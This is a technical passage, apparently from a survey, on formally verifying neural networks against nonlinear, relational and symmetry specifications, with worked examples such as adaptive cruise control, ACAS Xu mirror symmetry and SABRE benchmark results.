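The relaxation was very tight. When each pixel could change by up to 6 on a scale of 0 to 255, the results of the proofs and of gradient search differed by less than 0.9 percentage points. The networks had about 860,000 parameters, which was large for a verifier at the time, and verifying each image took 3 to 10 seconds.

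The verifier proved the specification for 93.5% of test images on one network and 84.3% on another. Ordinary robustness, at a radius of 8/255, was proved for only 24.61% of images on the first network. The verifier's success on the specification is partly due to a lenient threshold. A classifier that gives a picture of a cat an 80% probability of being an airplane and 20% of being a cat passes, because its expected distance is 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224. A classifier that is certain the cat is a frog also passes, with a distance of 0.21.

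Qin and colleagues also compared these two networks by plotting the class each predicted for blends of three vehicle pictures. The network with more proofs predicted animal classes less often. This supports the same conclusion as the pendulum experiment, but it rests on a visual impression of a few pictures.

In the third experiment, a classifier reads several handwritten digits and a program adds them up, as an accounting system might. The expected error in the total has to stay at or below 1. The classifier is small, with 15,880 parameters, but the specification is harder to relax because it multiplies the probabilities for the separate digits. With two digits there are 100 possible readings, and with four there are 10,000. The gap between proofs and gradient search, in percentage points, grew accordingly:

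| Digits added | Gap at a change of 2/255 | Gap at a change of 6/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 51.8 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives smaller gaps for two digits, under 1.5 points at 2/255 and about 13 at 6/255, and doesn't explain the difference. Either way, the method loses much of its precision when a specification multiplies uncertain quantities together. The classifier itself also fell short, meeting the specification for only 72.6% of two-digit sums and 53.3% of four-digit sums even with unaltered images.

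The appendix adds a specification that prevents a classifier from being completely confident. It sets a minimum for the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The gap was 19.9 points at 2/255 and close to 44 at 6/255. The formula printed for the verifier lacks a factor that the original condition requires, so an output can satisfy one and violate the other. If the experiment used the printed formula, its results concern a different property.

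### Making the property part of the network

Qin and colleagues designed a separate relaxation for each kind of specification. Current verifiers instead add the specification's squares, products and sums to the end of the network's graph of operations, in which each operation takes the results of earlier ones. They then bound the final result as they would bound an output score.

For the spinning body, the condition in VNN-LIB 2.0 needs three assertions after the network declaration:

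```
(assert (>= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.2))
(assert (> (* Y[0] Y[0]) (* X[0] X[0])))
```

The last line describes a rise in energy, leaving out the factor ½ because it appears on both sides. Roy and colleagues' grammar also allows products of more than two quantities, so it covers conditions of higher degree.

Linear bound propagation then works backwards from the result. It bounds the square of the output from above with the chord, 2.024*ω′* − 1.0157, and the square of the input from below with a tangent. The tangent at *ω* = 1.1 is 2.2*ω* − 1.21. Substituting *ω′* = 0.92*ω* gives

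energy change ≤ −0.1690*ω* + 0.0972,

which is at most −0.0718 on the input set. This is slightly weaker than the exact answer of −0.0768 but still a proof, and it required no optimisation solver. A better choice of tangent recovers the exact value, and the verifier can find one by gradient ascent, as it does for the slopes of ReLU bounds.

The software library behind α,β-CROWN applies this method to general computation graphs, with linear bounds for operations such as sigmoids, sines and cosines. PyRAT instead keeps the connection between inputs and outputs by using zonotopes, which express every quantity in terms of shared unknowns. For example, the spin rate becomes *ω* = 1.1 + 0.1*e* and the prediction becomes *ω′* = 1.012 + 0.092*e*, where *e* is the same unknown in both and lies between −1 and 1. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers credit this representation for the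 tool's ability to handle the new relations in VNN-LIB 2.0.

### Splitting curves as well as ReLUs

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier has to split the problem. A ReLU has two obvious cases, but a square or a sine has no natural place to split. α,β-CROWN uses GenBaB, a method Zhouxing Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024. GenBaB can split the input range of any nonlinear operation in the graph, whether it is part of the network or the specification. Each half has a shorter chord that lies closer to the curve.

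GenBaB must choose which operation to split and where. Trying every option would require a full bound computation for each, so GenBaB reuses linear bounds it has already computed to estimate how much each split would help. The best split point depends on the shape of the function and on the range, and the midpoint is often a poor choice. GenBaB therefore computes good split points for many ranges in advance and looks them up in a table while it runs.

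One competition benchmark gives an idea of the benefit, although it tests ordinary local robustness. It uses two small vision transformers, which are image networks whose internal layers multiply computed values and apply softmax. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed images that simple CROWN-style bounds could easily handle, along with most images that had known counterexamples. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 cases, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in about a second each. The team warns that the benchmark may fail to reveal unsound tools because most known counterexamples were removed.

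Splitting on ReLUs always terminates, but splitting the range of a curved function may not, because every piece of a parabola, however short, is still curved. If the input set for the spinning body also includes a body at rest, so that 0 ≤ *ω* ≤ 1.2, the energy still never rises, but at *ω* = 0 it stays constant. With the chord above and the exact curve below, the best upper bound on the energy change is 0.129, so the verifier splits the range in half. It proves the property on the upper half, from 0.6 to 1.2, but gets a bound of 0.032 on the lower half. It splits the lower half again with the same outcome. The remaining piece always includes *ω* = 0 and its bound is always slightly positive, so the verifier never finishes.

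Relaxing the requirement solves this. If the specification allows the energy to rise by 0.001, four halvings are enough, because the bound on the piece from 0 to 0.075 is about 0.0005. Some tolerance is reasonable for a learned model, since a network fitted to data is unlikely to predict exactly zero change for a body at rest. Whoever writes the specification has to choose the tolerance, and a proof then covers the weaker law.

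### An exact method for polynomials

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents Mosaic, a method that avoids the endless splitting when the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the specification consists of polynomial constraints joined by any combination of "and", "or" and "not". Mosaic is sound and complete for these problems.

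Mosaic first replaces the polynomial conditions with linear approximations and passes the simplified problem to an existing verifier. If the verifier proves the simplified property, the original property also holds. If it returns a counterexample, that counterexample may exist only because of the approximation, so Mosaic takes the surrounding region where the network is a single linear function and replaces the network with that function. This leaves a question about polynomials in a few variables, which an SMT solver can decide exactly. For the body at rest, the solver would have to find an *ω* with −0.0768*ω*² > 0, and none exists because *ω*² is never negative.

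Exact reasoning about polynomials takes a lot of computation, so Mosaic uses it only in regions where a linear verifier has found a possible violation. The method can also continue after the first real counterexample and map all the regions where the property fails. Engineers can use that map to retrain the network or to decide when a backup controller should take over. Mosaic handles polynomial specifications but not ones that contain a sine or a softmax, and it needs a network made of linear pieces.

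Teuber and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as their running example. A car follows another that drives at constant speed, and a network chooses the acceleration from the distance and the relative speed. The safety condition is naturally quadratic, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A simplified version shows where the terms come from. Let *p* be the gap between the cars and *v* the speed at which it is closing. The network adds an acceleration *a* to the closing speed for *T* seconds. If the gap is still closing at the end of that time, the closing speed has become *v* + *aT* and the remaining gap is *p* − *vT* − ½*aT*². Brakes that slow the car at a rate *B* need a distance of (*v* + *aT*)²/2*B* to stop the gap closing, so the network must satisfy

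(*v* + *aT*)² < 2*B*(*p* − *vT* − ½*aT*²).

This condition contains both the square of the network's output *a* and the product of *a* with the input *v*. An interval for *a* alone would be of little use because an acceleration that is safe at a distance of 100 metres may cause a crash at 10 metres.

### The cruise-control benchmark

The nonlinear adaptive cruise control benchmark in the 2026 competition uses one network and allows about 100 seconds for each of its 50 specifications. Ladner and colleagues list the results, but the benchmark's proposers had not sent them a description, so their report contains neither the formula nor its origin. The specification files are in VNN-LIB 2.0, so their conditions must be polynomial. The benchmark's name matches the example of Teuber and colleagues, but Ladner and colleagues do not connect the two.

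| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 39 |
| NNV | 18 | 1 | 19 |

The best three tools agree closely, and most of their answers are proofs, so the benchmark tests whether tools can both prove and refute nonlinear properties. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, did almost as well as α,β-CROWN.

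## Properties that compare two runs of a network

If a loan applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, a network that scores applications should not lower the score. This rule compares two scores, so a single run can't violate it. A counterexample is a pair of inputs that differ only in income, where the input with the higher income gets the lower score.

Researchers call such requirements relational properties, or hyperproperties. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define one by a set of input pairs (or longer lists of inputs) and a condition on all the inputs and outputs together:

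for every (*x*, *x′*) in the set, *P(x, x′, f(x), f(x′))* holds.

Most of the properties considered here are global, meaning that they cover the whole input domain. Local robustness needs only one run because the correct class of the central image is already known. When the central image can be any image, a second run is needed to determine the class for comparison.

### Monotonicity, robustness, fairness and agreement

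Monotonicity in input *i* requires

*f(x)* ≤ *f(x′)* whenever *xᵢ* ≤ *x′ᵢ* and all other inputs are equal.

Boetius and Leue mention medicine and aviation as fields where people want it. Designers can guarantee it through the network's architecture, but a network trained in the ordinary way needs a proof.

Global robustness limits how far any output can move when the input moves a little:

|*fₖ(x)* − *fₖ(x′)*| ≤ δ whenever no input value differs by more than ε.

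Lipschitz continuity is a closely related property that replaces the fixed limit δ with a constant *K* times the distance between *x* and *x′*, so the limit on the difference between the outputs tightens as the inputs get closer.

Several definitions of fairness compare two runs of a network. Dependency fairness requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex. Boetius and Leue call this definition overly simplistic because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network, even though other inputs, such as a postcode, may still reveal the attribute. Individual fairness requires similar outcomes for people who are similar in general. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes FairNNV, a tool that checks both requirements and reports the share of inputs in a data set around which it could prove them. The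 proofs cover only inputs close to those in the data set, so the reported share does not guarantee fairness for a new applicant.

The fourth property compares two networks *f* and *g*, for instance before and after retraining or compression. They agree to within δ if

|*fₖ(x)* − *gₖ(x)*| ≤ δ for every *x* in the input set.

This time both runs receive the same input and the weights differ.

### Why no classifier keeps its class everywhere

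The obvious global version of robustness would require a classifier to give any two inputs within ε of each other the same class. Boetius and Leue point out that a network can satisfy this only by giving every input the same class. For example, a photograph of a cat can be blended into one of a dog in steps smaller than ε. No step may change the class, so the dog must get the cat's class, and the same argument applies to any other two images. If a classifier assigns more than one class, any two inputs within ε of each other but on opposite sides of a decision boundary are a counterexample.

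Individual fairness has the same difficulty. A lender who approves some applicants and rejects others must, somewhere, treat two nearly identical people differently.

One solution is to limit how much the scores can change without requiring the class to stay the same, as the definition of global robustness above does. The class can then change near a boundary, where the two highest scores are almost equal. Suppose a verifier has proved that no score moves by more than δ. The gap between the top score and any other can then shrink by at most 2δ, so an input whose top score leads by more than 2δ keeps its class. After one global proof, checking this for each new input takes almost no time. The size of δ means little by itself, because multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten makes both δ and every gap ten times larger without changing any classification.

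The threshold of 2δ can be too cautious, because it allows for one score falling by δ while another rises by δ at the same input. The verifier VHAGaR looks for the threshold directly. It encodes both runs as a mixed-integer program and searches for the most confident input whose class a permitted change can still alter. Above that confidence, no permitted change alters the class. If the solver runs out of time, its upper limit on that confidence is still a valid threshold, though higher than necessary.

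Boetius and Leue describe another definition that adds an extra class meaning "not robust here". Two neighbouring inputs must get the same class unless at least one of them gets the extra class. The network can then separate cats from dogs with a strip of the extra class, provided the strip is wide enough that no two neighbouring inputs lie on opposite sides of it. The definition also allows the network to be unstable on images of pure noise, where nobody needs a reliable answer. But a network that puts every input in the extra class also meets the definition, so someone still has to measure how often a network gives a useful answer.

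None of these definitions says anything about whether the confident answers are right.

### Joining two copies into one network

Self-composition merges two copies of a network into one, so that an ordinary verifier can check a relational property. Boetius and Leue add a small network before the copies and another after them. The first turns a point in an ordinary box into a pair of linked inputs, and the second computes a number that is zero or more exactly when the condition holds. Both added networks are built by hand from standard layers rather than trained, so they express the property exactly.

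For monotonicity, the front network receives two candidate values *a* and *b* for input *i* and sorts them, using

max(*a, b*) = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + *b*

and a similar formula for the minimum. The back network subtracts one output from the other. For robustness, the front network receives an input *x* and a shift of at most ε in each value, adds them, and moves the result back into the input domain if it has left. For dependency fairness, it receives one person's data and fills in each possible value of the protected attribute in turn, which takes as many copies of the network as there are values.

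The original network has the relational property exactly when the joined network's output is never negative. Any verifier that accepts general computation graphs, such as α,β-CROWN, can therefore try to prove the property.

Their printed formula for monotonicity is flawed, however, because it orders the two runs by input *i* but lets all the other inputs differ between them. Two input vectors with the same value of *xᵢ* then count as a pair in either order, so the formula forces their outputs to be equal. Only a network whose output depends on input *i* alone could pass. A verifier would correctly refute the printed formula for almost any network, without showing whether the network is monotonic. An easy fix is to have the front network send the same values of the other inputs to both copies.

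Verification by self-composition takes a lot of computation. For an ACAS Xu network, self-composition raises the number of possible combinations of ReLU states from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. For global robustness, it also doubles the number of inputs from five to ten, which makes the problem harder for verifiers that split the input box. Boetius and Leue say that their formalism does not remove the need for specialised methods. It lets general verifiers attempt properties that have no specialised tool, and provides a baseline for the specialised tools that do exist.

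### How the bounds become loose

The second cost of self-composition is precision, and a network with two ReLUs is enough to show it:

*f(x)* = ReLU(*x*) − 0.5·ReLU(*x* − 1), with *x* and *x′* in [0, 2] and *x* ≤ *x′*.

The graph rises with slope 1 up to *x* = 1 and with slope ½ afterwards, so the function is monotone.

Suppose first that the verifier computes exact bounds for each copy separately. Each output lies in [0, 1.5], so the lowest difference *f(x′)* − *f(x)* these ranges allow is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. That difference would require *x′* = 0 and *x* = 2, which is the wrong order. Tightening the separate bounds cannot help, because they are already exact.

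Linear bounds can make use of the order. The first unit equals its input. Replacing the second unit with its upper line in one copy and a lower line of slope α in the other gives

*f(x′)* ≥ 0.75*x′* and *f(x)* ≤ *x* − 0.5α(*x* − 1).

With *x* ≤ *x′*, the best choice is α = ½, which gives a lower bound of −0.25 on the difference. This is much closer but still isn't a proof. The loss occurs at *x* = *x′* = 1, where both copies must return the same result, but the relaxation allows the second unit to output 0.5 in one copy and 0 in the other.

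Splitting the input range at 1 would fix this example, because the second unit changes state there. If it changed state at 1/3, a verifier that keeps halving ranges would never split exactly at that point. It would then never finish, as with the energy of the body at rest, because the true difference is exactly zero whenever the two inputs are equal. Splitting on the ReLU states of both copies does terminate, but may require a very large number of cases.

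### Tracking the difference

The alternative is to bound the difference between the runs directly. Let *d* = *x′* − *x*, which is at least 0. The first unit is always active, so its outputs in the two runs also differ by *d*. The inputs of the second unit differ by *d* as well. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, and never rises faster than its input, so its outputs differ by something between 0 and *d*. Therefore

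*f(x′)* − *f(x)* ≥ *d* − 0.5*d* = *d*/2,

which proves monotonicity with no splitting at all.

RaVeN, a verifier for relational properties, applies this idea to whole networks, as Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. For global robustness, each input difference starts in [−ε, ε]. At every layer, RaVeN multiplies the differences by the layer's weights. The added constants cancel, because both runs use the same ones. The differences then pass through the ReLUs. When a difference Δ going into a ReLU could have either sign and lies between *l* and *u*, the difference coming out lies between two straight lines:

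*l*(*u* − Δ)/(*u* − *l*) and *u*(Δ − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

With *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, these are (Δ − 1)/2 and (Δ + 1)/2. RaVeN also uses the ordinary bounds on each run. For example, if a unit is inactive in both runs, its output difference is zero whatever the difference between its inputs.

The interleaved twin-network encoding, one of the specialised methods Boetius and Leue refer to, includes the same differences in an optimisation problem. It encodes both copies of the network in full and adds a variable for the difference between each pair of matching units. In an exact encoding these variables would be redundant, since the differences can be computed by subtraction. They become useful once the solver relaxes the ReLUs, because the relaxed copies no longer have to behave alike, and the constraints on the differences restore part of the link between them.

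Tracking differences directly also works well for comparing two networks. Suppose compression changes the 0.5 in the example to 0.4, giving a network *g*. Taken separately, the output ranges [0, 1.5] and [0, 1.6] would allow the outputs to be 1.6 apart. But the hidden layers are identical, so *g(x)* − *f(x)* is 0.1·ReLU(*x* − 1), which is at most 0.1. In a deeper network, each layer adds a difference equal to the change in its weights multiplied by its inputs. The total stays small only if later layers do not amplify these differences too much.

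Difference tracking can also fail to verify a monotone function. If we replace the first unit of *f* with ReLU(*x* − 1), the function becomes 0.5·ReLU(*x* − 1), written as the difference of two units, and is still monotone. The two units always rise by the same amount, but the bounds don't record this. They only limit each unit's rise to between 0 and *d*, so in the worst case the first rises by 0 while the second rises by *d*, which gives −*d*/2. This is the same problem as with the cancelling units of *h* in the first worked examples, except that it now affects the differences between two runs instead of the values in one run.

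### One change, many inputs

Some relational properties involve many runs. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change, such as a fixed pattern of pixels, that causes errors on many images. Verifying each image separately allows a different pattern for each one, so it overestimates the damage a single pattern can do.

Reasoning about several runs jointly can rule out errors that separate bounds can't. Suppose the pattern has a strength *t* between −1 and 1, and linear bound propagation shows that the correct class leads by at least 0.5 + *t* on one image and at least 0.5 − *t* on another. Either bound can drop to −0.5, so neither image can be verified by itself. But the two bounds always add up to 1, so they can't both be negative, and no single *t* causes an error on both images. RACoon, a later relational verifier, tunes the slopes of the ReLU bounds in all the runs together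 to make weighted sums like this one as high as possible. RABBit adds branch and bound, splitting on the state of a single ReLU in one run. Fukuda and colleagues say they know of no other earlier relational verifier that uses branch and bound.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

SABRE, a verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, splits differently. It runs RaVeN first and, if that fails, picks a pair of matching units and splits on the sign of Δ, the difference between their inputs. The output difference lies between 0 and Δ if Δ is positive, and between Δ and 0 if Δ is negative. In the example with *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, the relaxation allowed an output difference of up to 0.5 before the split, even when Δ was 0. After the split, it allows only 0 when Δ is 0. The monotonicity example needed no split because the order of the inputs already determined the sign of Δ.

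SABRE solves a linear program for each case. It chooses the next split using the program's dual, an equivalent formulation that expresses the bound on the output as a sum of contributions from individual units. It uses these contributions to estimate, in almost no extra time, how much each possible split would tighten the bound.

The evaluation covered 817 global robustness problems on five benchmarks: ACAS Xu, two networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for small pictures (CIFAR) and one for German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved alone and how many more each kind of splitting solved. For single-unit splitting, it shows the better of two variants.

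| Benchmark | Units | Problems | RaVeN alone | Added by SABRE | Added by single-unit splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE another 204, leaving about 60% unsolved. Time limits ranged from 7 minutes for ACAS Xu to 2 hours for the hardest image problems. On the ACAS Xu problems that at least one of the splitting methods solved, SABRE used 34% of the time limit on average, compared with 88% and 89% for the two single-unit variants.

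Most of the gain on ACAS Xu comes from the kind of split rather than how the splits are chosen. When SABRE chose its splits at random, it still solved 44 additional problems, far more than single-unit splitting did with carefully chosen splits. The choice mattered more on the convolutional MNIST network, where random selection solved only 11 additional problems.

CIFAR is the exception. When the two images could differ by only 1/256 per pixel, each single-unit variant added 16 problems and SABRE added 5. At 3/256, each variant added 4 and SABRE added 8. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the CIFAR network's many undecided ReLUs and to the small input differences, which leave little for a sign split to remove. The blind spot described above may also contribute. Once the sign of a difference is known, SABRE cannot split on that pair again, even though the output difference can still be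 anything between 0 and Δ, so SABRE is incomplete. Splitting on both single units and differences could avoid this, an option that Fukuda and colleagues mention but SABRE does not use.

Problems also quickly get harder as more inputs can differ between the runs. In a separate test on 45 problems, SABRE solved 41 when an eighth of the input values could differ and 24 when all of them could. The average number of undecided ReLUs, out of 2,068, rose from 17 to 406.

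These proofs are "global" only within a limited region of inputs. On ACAS Xu, the pairs range over the large regions of flight conditions used in the original specifications. On the image benchmarks, both images must lie in a small box around one chosen picture, differing from it by no more than 12/256 in any pixel. The proofs cover every pair inside that box, which is more than local robustness does, but they don't cover most of the images the network could receive. The experiments are far from proving a limit on score changes over the full space of images.

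### Monotonic and isomorphic ACAS Xu

The two relational ACAS Xu benchmarks in the 2026 competition allowed about 100 seconds per problem. As with the cruise-control benchmark, Ladner and colleagues had no description of either, so they don't report which inputs and scores are paired in the monotonicity benchmark, or how closely the networks in the isomorphic benchmark must agree.

All 50 monotonicity properties, spread over 31 networks, are false. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV refuted every one, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, refuted 47. These results are not very surprising, because the networks approximate a table of scores and ordinary training does nothing to prevent small dips in the approximation. Any dip provides a counterexample, and gradient search can find one by looking for a point where the slope has the wrong sign.

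The results don't show whether the dips matter. Any fall in a score breaks the rule, whether by a millionth or by half, but the advice changes only if another score overtakes it. Engineers would learn more from a benchmark that allowed a small decrease, and the tools could probably prove that the looser rule holds in some cases.

The isomorphic benchmark gave them plenty to prove:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
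|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 32 |

Its name probably comes from the `isomorphic-to` declaration in VNN-LIB 2.0, which pairs networks of the same structure. All 45 original ACAS Xu networks have the same structure, so a pair could be two originals or an original and a modified copy.

Comparing two ACAS Xu networks was harder for most tools than checking one. On the ordinary ACAS Xu benchmark, with a similar time limit, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 problems and CORA solved 184 (99%). On the problems that compare two networks, only α,β-CROWN solved all of them, and CORA solved 64%.

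## Symmetries that must hold for every input

If a collision-avoidance network advises a left turn in one encounter, it should advise a right turn in the mirror image of that encounter. Like monotonicity, this rule compares two runs of a network, but here the first input determines the second.

Mathematicians describe a symmetry by a group, a set of transformations that includes the one that changes nothing. A group also contains the reverse of each of its members and the result of applying any two of them in succession. Write *gx* for the input *x* after transformation *g*. A network is invariant under the group if

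*f(gx)* = *f(x)* for every *g* in the group and every *x* in the input set.

It is equivariant if

*f(gx)* = *ρ(g)f(x)*,

where *ρ(g)* is a matching transformation of the output. Invariance is the special case in which *ρ(g)* changes nothing. Older verification papers use the word differently. In the survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), "invariance" means that a condition on the input implies a condition on the output, which has nothing to do with symmetry.

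A network that finds the largest number in a list should be invariant under reordering, while one that scores each item should be equivariant, so that the scores move with the items. A network that predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms needs both kinds of symmetry, because rotating the molecule leaves its energy unchanged but rotates the forces with it (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*).

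### The mirror image of an aircraft encounter

ACAS Xu's weak turns are 1.5 degrees per second and its strong turns are 3, both left and right, according to Sheikhi and Bak's *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*. Mirroring an encounter reverses the signs of the direction to the intruder and the intruder's heading, but leaves the other inputs, the distance and the two speeds, unchanged. The two weak turns swap scores, as do the two strong turns, and the score for "clear of conflict" stays the same.

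Mirroring also swaps left and right in the previous advice, which determines which of the 45 networks runs. The network used after "weak left" must therefore mirror the one used after "weak right". Only the nine networks used after "clear of conflict" must mirror themselves. The whole system needs 27 comparisons: nine of a network with itself, nine between weak-turn networks and nine between strong-turn networks.

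In VNN-LIB 2.0, these lines link the two runs and describe one kind of violation, assuming that zero still means straight ahead after rescaling:

```
(assert (== X2[0] X[0]))
(assert (== X2[1] (- X[1])))
(assert (== X2[2] (- X[2])))
(assert (== X2[3] X[3]))
(assert (== X2[4] X[4]))
(assert (> (- Y2[2] Y[1]) 0.01))
```

The last line matches any encounter whose mirror image has a "weak right" score more than 0.01 above the original's "weak left" score. A full query joins ten such comparisons with `or`, two for each output.

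The condition has to apply to the scores, because the chosen advice cannot always be symmetric. Suppose the intruder is straight ahead and flying in the same direction, but more slowly. This encounter is its own mirror image, so symmetric advice would have to be too, and only "clear of conflict" is. Advising a turn to either side would break the symmetry. Symmetric scores still allow a turn, because left and right tie and a fixed rule can choose between them.

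### Two queries instead of millions

Checking reflection symmetry takes only one comparison per pair of networks, but a list of *n* items has *n*! orderings. Bollig writes invariance under reordering as one logical formula that covers every ordering. He proves that an algorithm can decide any such formula for ReLU networks by translating each network into linear arithmetic. The translation is efficient relative to the length of the formula, but for ten inputs the formula includes 3,628,800 runs of the network.

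Most of these runs are unnecessary. Suppose a verifier has proved *f(ax)* = *f(x)* and *f(bx)* = *f(x)* for every *x* in the input set. Then

*f(abx)* = *f(bx)* = *f(x)*,

where *abx* means applying *b* first and then *a*. The first equality uses the result for *a* at the point *bx*, and the second uses the result for *b* at *x*. Reverse transformations come free, because *f(x)* = *f(aa⁻¹x)* = *f(a⁻¹x)*. It is therefore enough to check a set of generators, transformations from which every member of the group can be built. One swap of the first two items and one cycle, which moves every item along by one place and the last to the front, generate all *n*! orderings. Two queries, each with two runs, replace the whole formula. Equivariance works the same way as long as *ρ(ab)* = *ρ(a)ρ(b)*.

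The argument works only if the input set is closed under the group, meaning that no transformation in the group moves an input out of the set. Otherwise *bx* may lie outside the set, where the verifier has proved nothing. For example, the box in which every item lies between 0 and 1 is closed under reordering, but a small box around the list (0.3, 0.7) is not, because swapping the items gives a list near (0.7, 0.3). The boxes used for local robustness are rarely closed, so the shortcut is mainly useful for global properties.

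A tolerance makes the shortcut less attractive. If each generator can change the output by up to ε, then

|*f(abx)* − *f(x)*| ≤ |*f(abx)* − *f(bx)*| + |*f(bx)* − *f(x)*| ≤ 2ε,

and a transformation that takes *k* generator steps may change it by *k*ε. The same holds for equivariance if *ρ* never makes an error larger, which is true of swaps and rotations.

In a list of ten, swapping the fifth and sixth items with the two generators takes nine steps: four cycles to bring the pair to the front, one swap, and four cycles back. The error bound for this swap is therefore nine times the proved tolerance. Checking all nine swaps of neighbouring items requires more queries, and reversing the list then takes 45 steps. Checking all 45 possible swaps brings every reordering within nine steps. Whoever writes the specification can therefore reduce the total error by using more queries.

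### Why exact symmetry usually fails

Exact equality is seldom provable for a trained network because it is seldom true. Consider

*f(x)* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), with *x* in [−1, 1],

which equals |*x*| and is unchanged when *x* becomes −*x*. The symmetry depends on two weights being identical. If training ends with 1.01 in front of the second unit, *f*(1) is 1 and *f*(−1) is 1.01, and the equality fails everywhere except at zero.

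Training brings real networks close to this structure. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) examines an image network trained to give the same output for a picture and its mirror image. In its first layer, nearly every filter (a small pattern of weights that the network slides across the picture) had become roughly symmetric or roughly the mirror image of another filter. Even if these weights matched exactly, the outputs for a picture and its mirror image could still differ slightly on a computer, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits.

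A specification should therefore allow a tolerance, but a proof may still be difficult. Tracking differences between two runs worked for monotonicity and robustness because the same unit behaved similarly in both. Here *x* and −*x* can be far apart. With the weight of 1.01, the first unit outputs 1 in one run and 0 in the other when *x* = 1, so comparing it with itself is little help. It should be compared with its twin, the second unit, which receives exactly the same value in the mirrored run. Matching the twins leaves

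*f(−x)* − *f(x)* = 0.01·ReLU(*x*) − 0.01·ReLU(−*x*),

which lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

For larger networks, a tool could build the reflection into the first layer of a second copy and reorder that copy's hidden units to match their counterparts in the original. Both copies would then receive the same input and differ slightly in their weights, like a network before and after compression. The 2023 paper finds such pairings by matching filters according to how strongly they respond to images. An imperfect pairing would loosen the bounds but not invalidate the proof.

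### Rotation through any angle

Generators don't help with continuous rotation, because a one-degree turn generates only 360 rotations and misses every angle between them. A verifier can instead bound how fast the output changes as the input rotates.

Let *gₜ* be rotation through an angle *t*, measured in radians, and define

*Lf(x)* = the rate of change of *f(gₜx)* with respect to *t*, at *t* = 0.

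This is the Lie derivative of *f*. After the input has turned through *t*, turning a little further is the same as starting at *gₜx* and turning a little, so the rate at that moment is *Lf(gₜx)*. If the rate never exceeds *M* in size on an input set closed under rotation, adding up the changes along the way gives

|*f(gₜx)* − *f(x)*| ≤ *M*|*t*|.

Every rotation is equivalent to a turn of at most 180 degrees in one direction or the other, so no rotation changes the output by more than π*M*. For equivariance, the same argument applies to *ρ(gₜ)⁻¹f(gₜx)*, the output after it is turned back. In three dimensions, *M* has to cover rotation about every axis.

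*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) shows that for groups such as rotations, a network is exactly equivariant if and only if its Lie derivative is zero everywhere. A ReLU network that receives raw coordinates can't meet this condition for rotation invariance unless its output is constant, so the property has to allow a tolerance. The network is linear in each region where the same units are active, so its contour lines there are straight, but exact invariance requires circular ones.

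The rate is hard to bound because it is typically a sum of large terms that almost cancel. One example is a network that averages 100 units, each ReLU(*uₖ·x*), where the *uₖ* are vectors of length 1 in evenly spaced directions. For points at distance 1 from the centre, its output stays between 0.3182 and 0.3184. Each unit contributes between −0.01 and 0.01 to the rate, but the contributions nearly cancel, so the true rate is never above 0.01. A verifier that bounds the units separately has to allow for all 100 reaching 0.01 together, which gives *M* = 1 and a bound of 3.14 on how much the output can change over a half turn. Simple intervals give a tighter bound without using symmetry, since they place the output between 0 and 1.

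Even with the exact value *M* = 0.01, the bound *M*|*t*| for a half turn is 0.03, about 200 times the real change, because it does not account for rises and falls in the output cancelling as the input turns.

Depth also makes symmetry errors harder to bound. Gruver and colleagues show that a network's Lie derivative is a sum over its layers, in which each layer's symmetry error is multiplied by the slopes of all later layers. Until a verifier has determined which ReLUs are active, it has to bound products of uncertain slopes. Bounds calculated from the weights alone avoid searching through the possible ReLU activations but can be extremely loose. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (2025) bounds how far a network can stray from an exactly symmetric one. One factor in this bound is the most that a layer's symmetric part can stretch distances, raised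 to the number of layers minus one. For ten layers and a stretch of 2, that factor is 512.

### Using a known symmetry to shorten a proof

If a network is known to be symmetric, usually because its designers built the symmetry in, its other properties require less checking. For example, one of Katz and colleagues' specifications requires "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. If the system has mirror symmetry, proving this also proves that the matching network gives "strong left" when the intruder is near and approaching from the right.

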